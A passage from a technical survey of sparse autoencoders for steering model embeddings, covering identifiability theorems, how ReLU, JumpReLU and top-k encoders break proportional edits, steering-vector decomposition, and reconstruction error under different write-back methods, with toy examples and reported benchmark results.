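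Common training choices reduce this freedom but don't remove it. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) proves that a penalty on the squared weights makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder and leaves only rotations and reflections free. A singular value decomposition of the decoder then gives the principal directions, but each latent is still an arbitrary mixture of them. Tying the two matrices has a similar effect. According to *σ-PCA* (2023), any set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the same space as the principal directions minimises the error, because the loss weights all components equally.

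Even the principal components need not be concepts, since PCA selects directions by variance. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) constructs data in which a linear autoencoder with one latent finds the direction of greatest variance but learns nothing about a second, hidden direction that a nonlinear autoencoder can find. When there are more latents than dimensions, as in most SAEs, any decoder whose columns span the space allows perfect reconstruction, so reconstruction is even weaker evidence that the directions are concepts.

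### Sparse differences can fix the axes

Sparsity distinguishes the correct axes from the rotated ones. In the example with the rotated axes, an input that contains only the first concept, with strength 2, has the code (2, 0) on the correct axes and (1.41, −1.41) on the rotated ones. A linear encoder can't set small values to zero, but if each input contains only a few of the concepts, the correct linear encoder will produce zeros and the others won't.

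Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, obtain such data by training on differences between embeddings. In their example, the phrases "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each contain five concepts, but only three change. Taking differences also reduces the number of concepts that have to fit in the embedding's dimensions. A language model may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, but those that stay the same within every pair cancel.

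A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) has an affine encoder and an affine decoder, with no ReLU or top-k step. Training minimises the squared error in reconstructing the differences, subject to a ceiling on the average number of nonzero latents. In practice Joshi and colleagues limit the average absolute activation instead. Their theorem needs four assumptions:

1. The embedding is a linear function of the strengths of the concepts.
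2. The directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there are at most d of them.
3. The changes between pairs span every combination of these concepts.
4. For any two varying concepts, some pairs change one and leave the other alone. The sizes of the changes must also follow a continuous distribution, so that exact cancellations have probability zero.

The fourth assumption does not require finding pairs that differ in a single concept, or knowing which concepts changed. If ten concepts vary, every pair could differ in nine of them, as long as each concept sometimes stays the same. The assumption also allows the concepts to be correlated.

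Without the sparsity ceiling, the first three assumptions are enough to recover the concepts up to an invertible linear map. Let M be the matrix whose columns are the true directions of the varying concepts. Using M as the decoder and its pseudo-inverse as the encoder reconstructs every difference exactly, so any optimal decoder D and encoder E must do so too. Since the differences span all combinations of these directions, M = DEM. The matrix EM is square, and it is invertible because the columns of M are linearly independent. If L is the inverse of EM, then D = ML.

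This is not enough for steering, because column k of D is a weighted sum of the true directions, with weights L₁ₖ, L₂ₖ and so on. Adding it to an embedding can change every varying concept at once, as in the example with the rotated axes. Undoing the mixing would require learning L⁻¹ from pairs that differ in one known concept, and the method is supposed to make such pairs unnecessary.

The full theorem adds the fourth assumption and sets the ceiling to the true average number of changed concepts. L can then only reorder and rescale the latents, so every column of D is a multiple of one concept's direction. In the proof, the true solution meets the ceiling with zero error, so every optimal solution must also have zero error. The code of an optimal solution is then L⁻¹ times the true change. A latent that mixes several concepts is nonzero whenever any of them changes, so mixing raises the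 average number of nonzero latents above the ceiling.

For example, one dataset in the paper has equal numbers of word pairs that differ only in gender, only in language and in both, so an average of 4/3 concepts change per pair. If one latent responded to the sum of the two changes and the other to language alone, the first would be nonzero in every pair and the second in two thirds of them. That averages 5/3 nonzero latents per pair, which is too many. If gender and language always changed together, this code and the one with a latent for each concept would both average 2, so sparsity couldn't separate them.

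It also matters that the changes vary continuously in size. Suppose every change had size 1 and one latent measured gender minus language. This latent would be zero whenever both changed, and the mixed code would average 4/3, the same as the correct one. Real word pairs may be close to this case, since a switch from masculine to feminine is arguably about the same change each time.

When the theorem applies, the SSAE also has exact read-back, because it has no more latents than dimensions and its directions are independent. But its latents describe the change from one text to another, so a single embedding has no activation to scale. Joshi and colleagues instead steer by adding a multiple of a decoder column.

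### How well do SSAEs recover concepts?

Joshi and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true changes. They scored each model by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average absolute correlation between the true concepts and the latents, with each concept paired with a different latent to make the average as high as possible. A perfect score is 1. With 3, 4 and 10 varying concepts, SSAEs scored 0.999, 0.999 and 0.993, while an affine baseline scored 0.873, 0.835 and 0.769. This agrees with the theory, in which a linear map alone leaves the concepts mixed.

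They then used last-layer embeddings from the language model Gemma-2-2B. The comparison included Gemma Scope (a published collection of SAEs), three kinds of SAE they trained themselves, and a linear probe, which is a classifier trained with the concept labels.

| Data | SSAE | Best of the four SAEs | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.912 | 0.861 | 0.879 |
| Masculine to feminine | 0.902 | 0.854 | 0.868 |
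| Gender, language or both | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.856 |
| English to French or German | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.775 |
| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| Sycophancy | 0.707 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Refusal | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.900 |
| Bias in Bios (biographies) | 0.823 | 0.777 | 0.973 |

The SSAE beat the SAEs on every dataset, but the labelled probe did even better on the last four, which use more realistic text. The largest gain was on the correlated pair of concepts, French and German, but this gain depended on the model. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the SSAE scored 0.709 on these pairs, compared with 0.697 for a published SAE. On sycophancy, the SSAE had the lowest score of all the methods, 0.430.

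These scores also need caution because MCC can be high for codes that contain no information. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reported this in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, which shares two authors with the SSAE work. With many latents and few samples, some latent will correlate with any concept by chance. Random noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many latents as samples. The researchers advise against relying on MCC once the number of latents exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples. The word-pair datasets have only 100 to 200 pairs, and the SSAEs for language models had as many latents as embedding dimensions, so these experiments are far beyond that limit. MCC also rises towards 1 for mixed codes when the concepts are strongly correlated. That bias should have raised the SAEs' scores on French and German, so it doesn't explain why they were low.

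The steering tests avoid part of this problem, because they measure the cosine similarity between the steered embedding and the embedding of a text in which the concept actually changed. SSAEs usually came closest to the target. An English-to-French direction learned from words for occupations also worked on household objects, where the directions from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. Using more latents than there were varying concepts improved the cosine similarity, even though MCC dropped sharply, from 0.990 to 0.761 for English to French. Either MCC doesn't measure something that matters for steering, or steering can succeed with directions that the theorem doesn't cover.

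Joshi and colleagues also added a gender direction to Gemma's last layer as it generated text. All three unsteered continuations of "The physicist worked late in the laboratory to" used male pronouns. At strength 0.5, all three still did. One used female pronouns at strength 1, and all three did at strength 2. At strength 5, only two used female pronouns, and one of those began in Japanese. Three continuations are too few to estimate a trend, but the pronouns clearly didn't change in proportion to the strength, even though the displacement did. Joshi and colleagues don't claim that SSAEs are better than SAEs in general, and they left out large benchmarks.

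### Would a second training run find the same latents?

The SSAE theorem is about finding the true concepts, which nobody can check directly in a real language model. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a definition that can be checked. It calls an SAE identifiable if two independent training runs give nearly the same decoder directions and codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. If the runs disagree, at least one of them has not found the true concepts. This requirement is still weaker than finding the true concepts, because runs that agree may share the same mistake.

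Two encoders can share the same dictionary directions and still give the same vector different codes. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary in which one vector has two equally sparse codes. In the toy dictionary, the vector (1.6, 0.8) is d₁ + d₃, with the code (1, 0, 1), but it is also 1.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, with the code (1.6, 0.8, 0). Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the vector exactly. Doubling latent 1 moves the embedding by 1 with the first code and by 1.6 with the second. Doubling latent 3 does nothing with the second code, because that latent is 0. The size of an edit with a given gain therefore depends on which code the encoder happens to output.

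Their positive theorem covers ordinary SAEs with more latents than dimensions, and its conditions differ from those for SSAEs:

| | Joshi and colleagues (SSAE) | Nelson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What training recovers | true concepts, up to order and scale | the same latents in each run, up to order and sign |
| Number of latents | as many as the varying concepts, at most d | can exceed d |
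| Decoder directions | linearly independent | nearly perpendicular among latents active in any two inputs |
| Variety in the data | each concept sometimes changes without each other one | latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations |
| Sizes of activations | continuous distribution | activations for each support fill a region of positive volume |
| Reconstruction error | zero | small, with closer agreement as it shrinks |

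The main difference is the condition on the directions. Nelson and colleagues require that, for any two inputs, the decoder roughly preserve the length of every code that uses only latents active on at least one of them. The three toy directions fail this when two inputs together use all of them, because one combination decodes to zero. SSAEs can handle directions that are close together, as long as they are independent. Latents 1 and 3 of the toy dictionary would be acceptable, although their cosine similarity is 0.6. Joshi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are often correlated in language models. However, SSAEs are limited to d varying concepts and assume that the embedding is linear in them.

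Both theorems require varied data. Nelson and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found that their original condition on the activations was too weak. The table gives the corrected condition.

Their experiments suggest that an almost linear encoder itself makes it harder for separate training runs to select the same latents. On artificial data with 4,096 concepts in 768 dimensions, they trained SAEs that keep the 40 largest activations by absolute size. For the same input, the latents used by two runs overlapped by 0.487 (the number of shared latents divided by the number used by at least one run). When they kept the learned directions but replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower method that picks latents one at a time, the overlap rose to 0.914. An encoder that repeats its selection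 step five times, trained with a penalty on directions that are not close to perpendicular, reached 0.997.

This did not carry over to a real language model. On vectors from Pythia-160M, the overlap was 0.398 for an ordinary top-k SAE and 0.631 for the variant that selects by absolute size. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but an overlap of only 0.375. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the problem is in training rather than in what the encoder can compute. At an overlap of 0.398, a gain may move an embedding in one run and leave it unchanged in the next because the matching latent is inactive.

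## Where do ReLU, thresholds and top-k selection break proportionality?

A sparse encoder applies a nonlinear function σ. A single edit is still linear in the step, because the encoder runs only once, on the original embedding. The nonlinearity matters when the encoder processes a second vector. This happens when someone rescales the embedding, applies the same gains to other embeddings, encodes the steered embedding to check the result, or makes several edits and re-encodes before each one.

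### Rescaling the embedding

Some software rescales embeddings to length 1 and some doesn't, so the same text can have two embeddings that differ by a constant factor. This factor is harmless if the encoder is positively homogeneous, because doubling the embedding then doubles every activation. A given gain moves the embedding twice as far, so the steered embedding also exactly doubles.

The embedding x = (2, 0.5) from the toy dictionary has the pre-activations 2, 0.5 and 1.6. The table compares its code with that of 2x = (4, 1) for five encoders:

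| Encoder | Code of (2, 0.5) | Code of (4, 1) | Does the code double? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | (2, 0.5, 1.6) | (4, 1, 3.2) | yes |
| top-1, no bias | (2, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | yes |
| ReLU, bias −1 on every latent | (1, 0, 0.6) | (3, 0, 2.2) | no |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.8 | (2, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 3.2) | no |
| top-1, bias 0.5 on latent 3 | (0, 0, 2.1) | (4, 0, 0) | no |

Top-k without a bias preserves proportionality under positive scaling, because multiplying all the pre-activations by the same positive number doesn't change their order. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes ReLU and top-k as projections, which replace the pre-activations with the nearest point in some set. For ReLU, the set contains all vectors without negative entries, and for top-k, the vectors must also have at most k nonzero entries. Any positive multiple of a vector in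 either set is also in that set, so the nearest point scales with the input.

A bias of −1 subtracts 1 from a pre-activation whatever its size, so doubling the embedding triples latent 1, from 1 to 3. A gain of 2 on that latent therefore moves the original embedding by 1 and the doubled one by 3. With JumpReLU, doubling the embedding raises latent 3's pre-activation from 1.6 to 3.2, which puts it over the threshold. A bias can also change which latent top-k selects, as in the last row.

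Many encoders first subtract a vector b_pre from the embedding, and this vector counts as a bias too. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) combines the two into one bias, b = b_enc − W_enc b_pre. An encoder with b_enc = 0 can still fail the test, because its code doubles when x − b_pre doubles, which is not the same as doubling x. In practice, most SAEs need embeddings at the same scale as in training.

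### One affine map for each support

The same gains can also act differently on different embeddings. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, show that ReLU, JumpReLU and top-k all reduce to the same operation once the support is known. They multiply the pre-activations by a diagonal matrix P, with ones for the latents in the support and zeros for the others. With the matrices E, D and S from the linear case, the steered embedding is

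x′ = x + D(S − I)P(Ex + b)

P depends only on the support, so the edit is one affine map for all embeddings that share a support and a different affine map when the support changes. The edit is therefore piecewise affine in the input, and Budd and colleagues show that the pieces are convex regions with flat sides.

Steering a whole database by matrix multiplication would require a separate matrix for each support. There are about 10⁹⁵ ways to choose 32 active latents out of 12,288, the numbers in Shin and Kim's SAE, although a database can't contain more supports than embeddings. Scaling a single latent requires only two maps, one for embeddings where the latent is active and the identity for the rest. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the latent's own pre-activation determines which map applies, but with top-k the choice also depends on the competing latents.

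With ReLU, the two maps agree at the boundary because the activation falls to zero before the latent switches off. JumpReLU and top-k produce jumps at the boundary. In the toy dictionary with top-1 selection, latent 1 is active for (2, 0.99), and doubling it moves the embedding to (4, 0.99). For (2, 1.01), latent 3 has the largest pre-activation, so latent 1 is inactive and doubling it does nothing. The distance between the two embeddings therefore grows from 0.02 to about 2.

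The set of active latents can differ a lot between similar inputs. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents that were active on a noun with and without adjectives in front of it, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel". They used 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, and SAEs for language models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Adding adjectives typically deactivated 20% to 60% of the noun's latents. Scaling one of these latents would steer the plain noun but have no effect on the longer phrase. With top-k, some loss is unavoidable because each newly active latent has to displace another.

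It isn't clear how much of this loss is due to σ, because an adjective also changes the model's hidden state. Bolik and colleagues looked at the pre-activations of lost latents that had been active in earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of them were close to zero at the noun, which is consistent with the latents having fallen below their thresholds. In Mistral-7B, almost all were clearly negative, so the embedding had moved well away from those latents.

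A similar problem affects images, where an SAE encodes each patch separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) report in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that a latent for an object often has holes, patches inside the object where it is inactive. Scaling the latent would change the object everywhere except in the holes. They attribute the holes partly to training, which does not favour latents that cover a whole region. When they added a term that rewards agreement between neighbouring patches, the SAEs recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data. Reconstruction became less accurate, mostly in fine detail.

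### What a second encoding returns

Suppose someone scales latent 1 for x = (2, 0.5) and adds the decoded change to the original embedding. With an activation of 2, the steered embedding is (2γ, 0.5), and its pre-activations are 2γ, 0.5 and 1.2γ + 0.4. These are affine in the gain, but σ still has to act on them:

| Gain γ | ReLU, no bias | JumpReLU, threshold 1.8 | top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.5, 0.4) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) |
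| 0.4 | (0.8, 0.5, 0.88) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.88) |
| 0.8 | (1.6, 0.5, 1.36) | (0, 0, 0) | (1.6, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (2, 0.5, 1.6) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| 1.1 | (2.2, 0.5, 1.72) | (2.2, 0, 0) | (2.2, 0, 0) |
| 1.2 | (2.4, 0.5, 1.84) | (2.4, 0, 1.84) | (2.4, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 0.5, 2.8) | (4, 0, 2.8) | (4, 0, 0) |

With ReLU, read-back is proportional for every gain in the table, although latent 3 changes along with latent 1. With JumpReLU, latent 3 jumps from 0 to 1.8 when the gain passes about 1.17, and latent 1 drops to 0 when the gain falls below 0.9. With top-1, latent 3 replaces latent 1 below a gain of 0.5, and latent 2 replaces latent 3 below about 0.08. If you remove latent 1 and then encode the result, latent 2 is active, although the edit added nothing along d₂.

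The general rule uses the read-back matrix G = ED, whose entry G_ji is the amount that a step of 1 on latent i adds to the pre-activation of latent j. If a_j is the original pre-activation of latent j, a step δ on latent i changes it to

a_j + δG_ji

As long as the support stays the same, each active latent j changes by δG_ji and each inactive latent stays at zero, so read-back is proportional. For JumpReLU, latent j reaches its threshold θ_j at

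δ = (θ_j − a_j) / G_ji

For latent 3 in the example, this gives (1.8 − 1.6) / 0.6 = 0.33. A step of 0.33 on an activation of 2 is a gain of 1.17. ReLU follows the same formula with θ_j = 0, if a_j includes the bias. For top-k, an active latent j and an inactive latent l change places at

δ = (a_j − a_l) / (G_li − G_ji)

Latents 1 and 3 cross at a step of (2 − 1.6) / (0.6 − 1) = −1, or a gain of 0.5. The proportional range extends from zero to the first step in each direction at which any latent crosses.

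Each region is convex, so a straight line that starts and ends in the same region never leaves it. If the support at the largest planned step is the same as the original support, read-back is therefore proportional for every smaller step in that direction.

Within a region, a nonlinear encoder can return steps more accurately than a linear one, which can't return every step exactly when there are more latents than dimensions. σ keeps inactive latents at zero until interference pushes them to the threshold, so only the entries of G that link the edited latent to active latents affect the result. In the table, top-1 returns every gain above 0.5 exactly, even though the dictionary has three latents in two dimensions.

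The proportional range may be narrow in a real SAE because so many latents could switch on or off. In Shin and Kim's, 12,256 latents are inactive for any one sentence, and the gap between the 32nd and 33rd largest pre-activations is probably small. Bolik and colleagues ran a related test on language models. They added a random mixture of up to 2,000 decoder directions to a hidden state, encoded the result, and counted the latents that had disappeared. For the Gemma models, mixtures with positive weights caused substantial losses, mainly in early and middle layers, while mixtures with negative weights caused few. For GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, both kinds caused high losses. But the added vector had the same norm as the hidden state, so these results don't show how often a typical edit to one latent changes which latents are active.

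### Repeated edits

If the code stays fixed, a gain of 0.8 followed by a gain of 1.25 restores the original embedding. If the encoder runs again after the first edit, the second gain may not restore it. With the JumpReLU encoder, the first edit takes (2, 0.5) to (1.6, 0.5), where latent 1 is below its threshold and so becomes zero. The second gain multiplies that zero, so the embedding stays at (1.6, 0.5).

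The order of edits can also matter. With this encoder, latent 3 is inactive at (2, 0.5), so doubling it changes nothing, and a gain of 1.2 on latent 1 then gives (2.4, 0.5). Applying the gain on latent 1 first raises latent 3 to 1.84, and doubling latent 3 then moves the embedding to about (3.50, 1.97).

Encoding once, making every edit to that code, and decoding at the end avoids these problems. Adding fixed multiples of decoder directions also avoids them, since it doesn't involve the encoder.

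### Properties with two sides

A negative gain makes an activation negative, but encoding the result again with ReLU, JumpReLU or ordinary top-k won't recover that negative value. In the toy dictionary with ReLU and no bias, a gain of −1 on latent 1 takes (2, 0.5) to (−2, 0.5), which encodes to (0, 0.5, 0). A gain of −2 gives the same code, so the second encoding doesn't show how large the reversal was.

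*Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the issue by decoding the edited code directly. To make a recorded voice sound like another group of speakers, it sets latents associated with the original group to −α and those associated with the target group to +α. It changes only latents that top-k already selected, so inactive target latents stay at zero.

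Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that nonnegative codes are a poor fit for properties with two opposite sides, such as male and female. An SAE that can't use negative activations needs a separate latent for each side, with opposite directions. A gain on the "male" latent then has no effect on inputs where only the "female" latent is active. With a single signed latent, a gain of 2 would make male inputs more male and female inputs more female, and a gain of −1 would swap the two.

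To explain where the restriction comes from, they start with sparse coding, which finds the best code for each embedding separately. With a fixed decoder, it minimises

½‖x − Dz − b_dec‖² + λR(z)

where R is a penalty on codes that aren't sparse. The proximal gradient method solves such problems in repeated steps. Each step first changes z to reduce the squared error, then moves it to a nearby point with a lower penalty. Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1, the first part gives Dᵀ(x − b_dec). This is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, like the first part of an SAE encoder. The second part is σ, and its form depends on the penalty:

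| Penalty on nonnegative codes | Resulting σ |
|---|---|
| sum of the activations | subtract λ, then apply ReLU |
| number of active latents | JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ) |
| no penalty, but at most k active latents | top-k |

Keeping a pre-activation u adds λ to the penalty, while setting it to zero adds u²/2 to the error. Keeping it gives a lower total when u is above √(2λ), which is the JumpReLU threshold. An SAE encoder is therefore like a single step of the method, except that its matrix and bias are learned freely.

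This also explains the results of the rescaling test. If the embedding and the code both double, the squared error quadruples, but the sum of the activations only doubles and the number of active latents stays the same. The error then matters more relative to the penalty, so the best code is no longer double the original. A limit of k latents doesn't trade off against the error, so the best code does double.

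Zhu and colleagues' AbsTopK keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, so activations can be negative. Chatzoudis and colleagues used the same rule for images. Without a bias, multiplying the embedding by any number, including a negative one, multiplies the code by the same number.

AbsTopK still has crossings. With k = 1 in the toy dictionary, as the gain on latent 1 falls from 1 to −1, the latent becomes inactive at a gain of 0.5 and active again at −0.25, where its activation is −0.5. The support is the same at both ends but not in between, so the quick check for a range of steps, which compares only the endpoints, doesn't work with AbsTopK.

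Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with top-k and JumpReLU on six benchmark tasks, at two layers of each of four language models. AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. It won all 16 comparisons on the two tasks that remove latents and measure the effect on classifiers. There is less evidence that a single latent represents both sides of a property. Their main example is a latent that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

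They also tested steering for safety. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 17.0 to 81.3. JumpReLU reached 79.1 and top-k 78.2. The difference in means, which subtracts the average hidden state of one labelled set of examples from that of another, reached 80.6. In the other three settings, the difference in means scored 0.3 to 1 point higher than AbsTopK on safety.

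Earlier studies had found that this simple method steered better than SAEs, which was one motivation for AbsTopK. But Jørgensen and Hansen have since reported that SAEs with ordinary JumpReLU encoders can outperform simple baselines, so negative activations don't seem necessary for good steering.

### Why encoding a steering vector is misleading

The difference in means is an example of a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. Encoding such a vector with an SAE looks like an easy way to find out which latents it affects. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, identified two reasons why this gives misleading results. If p and n are hidden states with and without the behaviour, encoding their difference gives

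σ(E(p − n) + b)

while the change in the latents is

σ(Ep + b) − σ(En + b)

The first reason is the bias, which acts on both p and n but has nothing to balance in their difference. Mayne and colleagues made a steering vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts for Gemma-2-2B. They encoded this vector and a vector of zeros. The strongest latent was the same for both, with an activation of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros. The two vectors shared four of their five strongest latents, so the steering vector's code was mostly a product of the bias.

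The steering vector was much shorter than a typical hidden state, but lengthening it doesn't solve the problem. Hidden states share some components across all prompts, and the bias compensates for them. For example, random prompts have a large negative component along the strongest latent's direction, and a positive bias brings that latent's average pre-activation back to about zero. Subtracting one hidden state from another removes this shared component, and scaling the difference can't restore it. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly distinguishes a shift that is the same for every input from a signal that varies. If the shift is much larger than the signal, a latent is either always active or always inactive.

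The second reason is that latents cannot have negative activations. Of the latents that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were stronger on the prompts without corrigibility, so the steering vector should lower them, but the encoder can only return zero for them. The encoder can also activate a latent that has nothing to do with the behaviour. Latent 14004 was strong on the prompts without corrigibility, and its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of latent 3517, so moving away from the direction of latent 14004 moves towards that of latent 3517. Latent 3517 was active in the encoding of the steering vector, although it was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

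Mayne and colleagues suggested encoding p and n separately and then subtracting the codes. This keeps the inputs close to the training data and allows negative changes, but it combines the errors of two reconstructions. Later work trained autoencoders directly on differences. Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoders do this and allow signed codes. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) matches each hidden state from one set of texts with the most similar one from another set and trains an SAE on the differences. The SAE's decoder has no bias, so every decoded vector is a sum of decoder directions.

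Training on differences addresses the first problem. The activations still can't be negative, so an increase and a decrease in the same property need separate latents. Hiramatsu and colleagues found directions related to refusal in a steering vector for unsafe behaviour, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

### Is the activation itself correct?

A gain multiplies the activation the encoder returns, which may not be the best one. Sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every embedding, while an SAE computes the activations in one pass through a trained encoder. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-layer encoder can't eliminate this gap for all sparse codes, even when the embedding contains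 enough information to recover them.

Suppose an encoder without a bias recovers every code that has one or two active latents. A code with only latent i active, at 1, decodes to d_i and gives latent i a pre-activation of G_ii, so G_ii must be 1. If latent j is also active at 1, the pre-activation of latent i becomes 1 + G_ij. This must still be 1, so G_ij is 0. The same holds for every pair, so G is the identity matrix, which is impossible with more latents than dimensions, as in the linear case.

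The published proof uses ReLU, but these steps only require σ to leave the values it keeps unchanged, so they also apply to JumpReLU and top-k. A bias doesn't help if the activations vary in size, because the encoder would have to return both 1 and 2 correctly, which forces the bias to zero.

In the toy dictionary, the code (1, 0, 1) decodes to (1.6, 0.8). The encoder gives this embedding the pre-activations 1.6, 0.8 and 1.6, so top-2 selection returns (1.6, 0, 1.6). These are the right latents, but both activations are 60% too large because each pre-activation includes part of the other latent's contribution. Doubling latent 1 still moves the embedding in proportion to the step, but it moves it by 1.6 instead of 1, the amount in the original code.

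The encoder can also activate the wrong latents. With ReLU and a bias of −1, the toy encoder encodes (2, 0.5) as (1, 0, 0.6), the result of one proximal step with λ = 1. The exact solution to the same problem is (1, 0, 0), so scaling latent 3 would move the embedding along a direction that solution doesn't use.

Shrinkage also makes activations inaccurate, but it is easier to correct if it affects all activations equally. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) measures shrinkage with a single factor that compares the size of the reconstructions with the size of the inputs. Errors from the amortisation gap depend on which other latents are active, so no single factor can remove them.

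The theorem concerns the worst case, so an encoder may still be accurate on most real embeddings. It also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt tested such alternatives on artificial data with 16 latents in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the directions and the codes, the correlation between recovered and true codes was over 10% higher for sparse coding than for the SAE. Encoders with an extra layer did only slightly better than the SAE. When the true codes were available for training, the widest of these encoders improved the correlation by about 0.1.

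O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt also trained three methods on hidden states from GPT-2 Small. An encoder with one extra layer had a reconstruction error of 0.055, compared with 0.061 for an ordinary SAE. Its latents were easier to describe. When a language model predicted where each latent would be active, the median score was 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the SAE. The third method optimised the code separately for each input, which should have reduced the gap, but its error was higher, at 0.070. The researchers suspect it did worse because they had not tuned it for an experiment of this size.

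## How does reconstruction error enter the steered embedding?

An SAE rarely reproduces an embedding exactly. Decoding the unedited code of an embedding x gives x̂ = x + ε, where ε is the reconstruction error. How the program applies an edit determines whether the steered embedding includes this error.

With replacement write-back, the decoded, edited code becomes the new embedding. With difference write-back, the program decodes the code before and after the edit and adds only the change to the original embedding. For a step δ on latent i, the results are:

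- replacement: x + ε + δd_i
- difference: x + δd_i

At a strength of 1, the results of replacement and difference write-back differ by exactly the reconstruction error ε, for any edit to any number of latents. In the toy dictionary with top-1 selection, the embedding (2, 0.5) is reconstructed as (2, 0), so ε is (0, −0.5). Scaling latent 1 by 1.5 gives (3, 0) with replacement and (3, 0.5) with difference write-back.

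The reconstruction error ε can be larger than the change made by steering. Shin and Kim's SAE captured about 93% of the variance, so the length of ε is typically about √0.07, or 26%, of the embedding's distance from the mean. If the 32 active latents contributed equally and at right angles to one another, each would account for about 17% of that distance. Doubling one latent would then move the embedding by about 17% of the distance, which is less than the error.

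Difference write-back avoids this problem for edits to a single latent, but it requires the original embedding. Someone who has stored only the codes has to use replacement.

### Scaling every active latent

The error returns when an edit scales all the active latents by the same gain, because the change is then a multiple of the whole reconstruction. Suppose the encoder subtracts a vector b, usually close to the average embedding, and the decoder adds it back. Replacement gives

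b + γ(x − b + ε)

Difference write-back can also multiply the change by a strength λ. With α = λ(γ − 1), the result is

x + α(x̂ − b) = x + α(x − b) + αε

We call x − b the signal. Replacement multiplies both the signal and the error by γ, so the ratio of error to signal is the same as in the plain reconstruction. Difference write-back gives b + (1 + α)(x − b) + αε. This multiplies the signal by 1 + α but the error by only α, so the ratio falls to α/(1 + α) of its original value.

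Doubling every latent in the toy example would turn the embedding (2, 0.5) into (4, 1) if there were no reconstruction error. Replacement gives (4, 0), which is off by 1, and difference write-back gives (4, 0.5), which is off by 0.5.

The advantage of difference write-back shrinks as the edit gets stronger. The ratio falls to 9% of its original value at α = 0.1, 50% at α = 1, and 91% at α = 10. The advantage also depends on amplifying the latents. Halving every activation (γ = 0.5, λ = 1) gives the two methods the same relative error, and at smaller positive gains difference write-back does worse. At a gain of 0, replacement returns b, while difference write-back returns b − ε, which is b plus everything the SAE failed to capture.

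### Visual Sparse Steering

Chatzoudis and colleagues built Visual Sparse Steering (VS2) on difference write-back to improve CLIP's zero-shot classification, which matches pictures to captions. They used two versions of CLIP's image encoder, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which divide a picture into patches 32 and 16 pixels wide. Each version produces a summary vector for the whole picture. They trained top-k SAEs on these vectors, without labels, using each dataset's training images. Each SAE had 3,072 latents, with 64 active at a time for ViT-B/32 and 256 for ViT-B/16.

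The algorithm has three steps:

1. Encode the embedding x to get its code z.
2. Decode γz and z, and subtract the second result from the first to get a steering vector v.
3. Add λv to x.

The program then rescales the result to the original length of x. The method amplifies every active latent equally, so nobody has to choose a concept.

Chatzoudis and colleagues state the comparison between the two write-backs as Proposition 3.1. They prove it with the algebra above, substituting x + ε for x̂, collecting the terms in x − b, and dividing the length of the error by the length of the signal.

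The proposition treats everything in x − b as signal. If the part that the SAE misses were only noise, replacement would be the better method, because it would remove that noise. The experiments make this unlikely. The table gives the percentage of images that each method classified correctly in CIFAR-100 (small pictures of 100 kinds of object), CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 varied classes):

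| Dataset and encoder | Plain CLIP | Reconstruction | Amplified reconstruction | VS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/32 | 61.07 | 58.22 | 62.69 | 64.52 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 63.96 | 63.42 | 66.81 | 68.08 |
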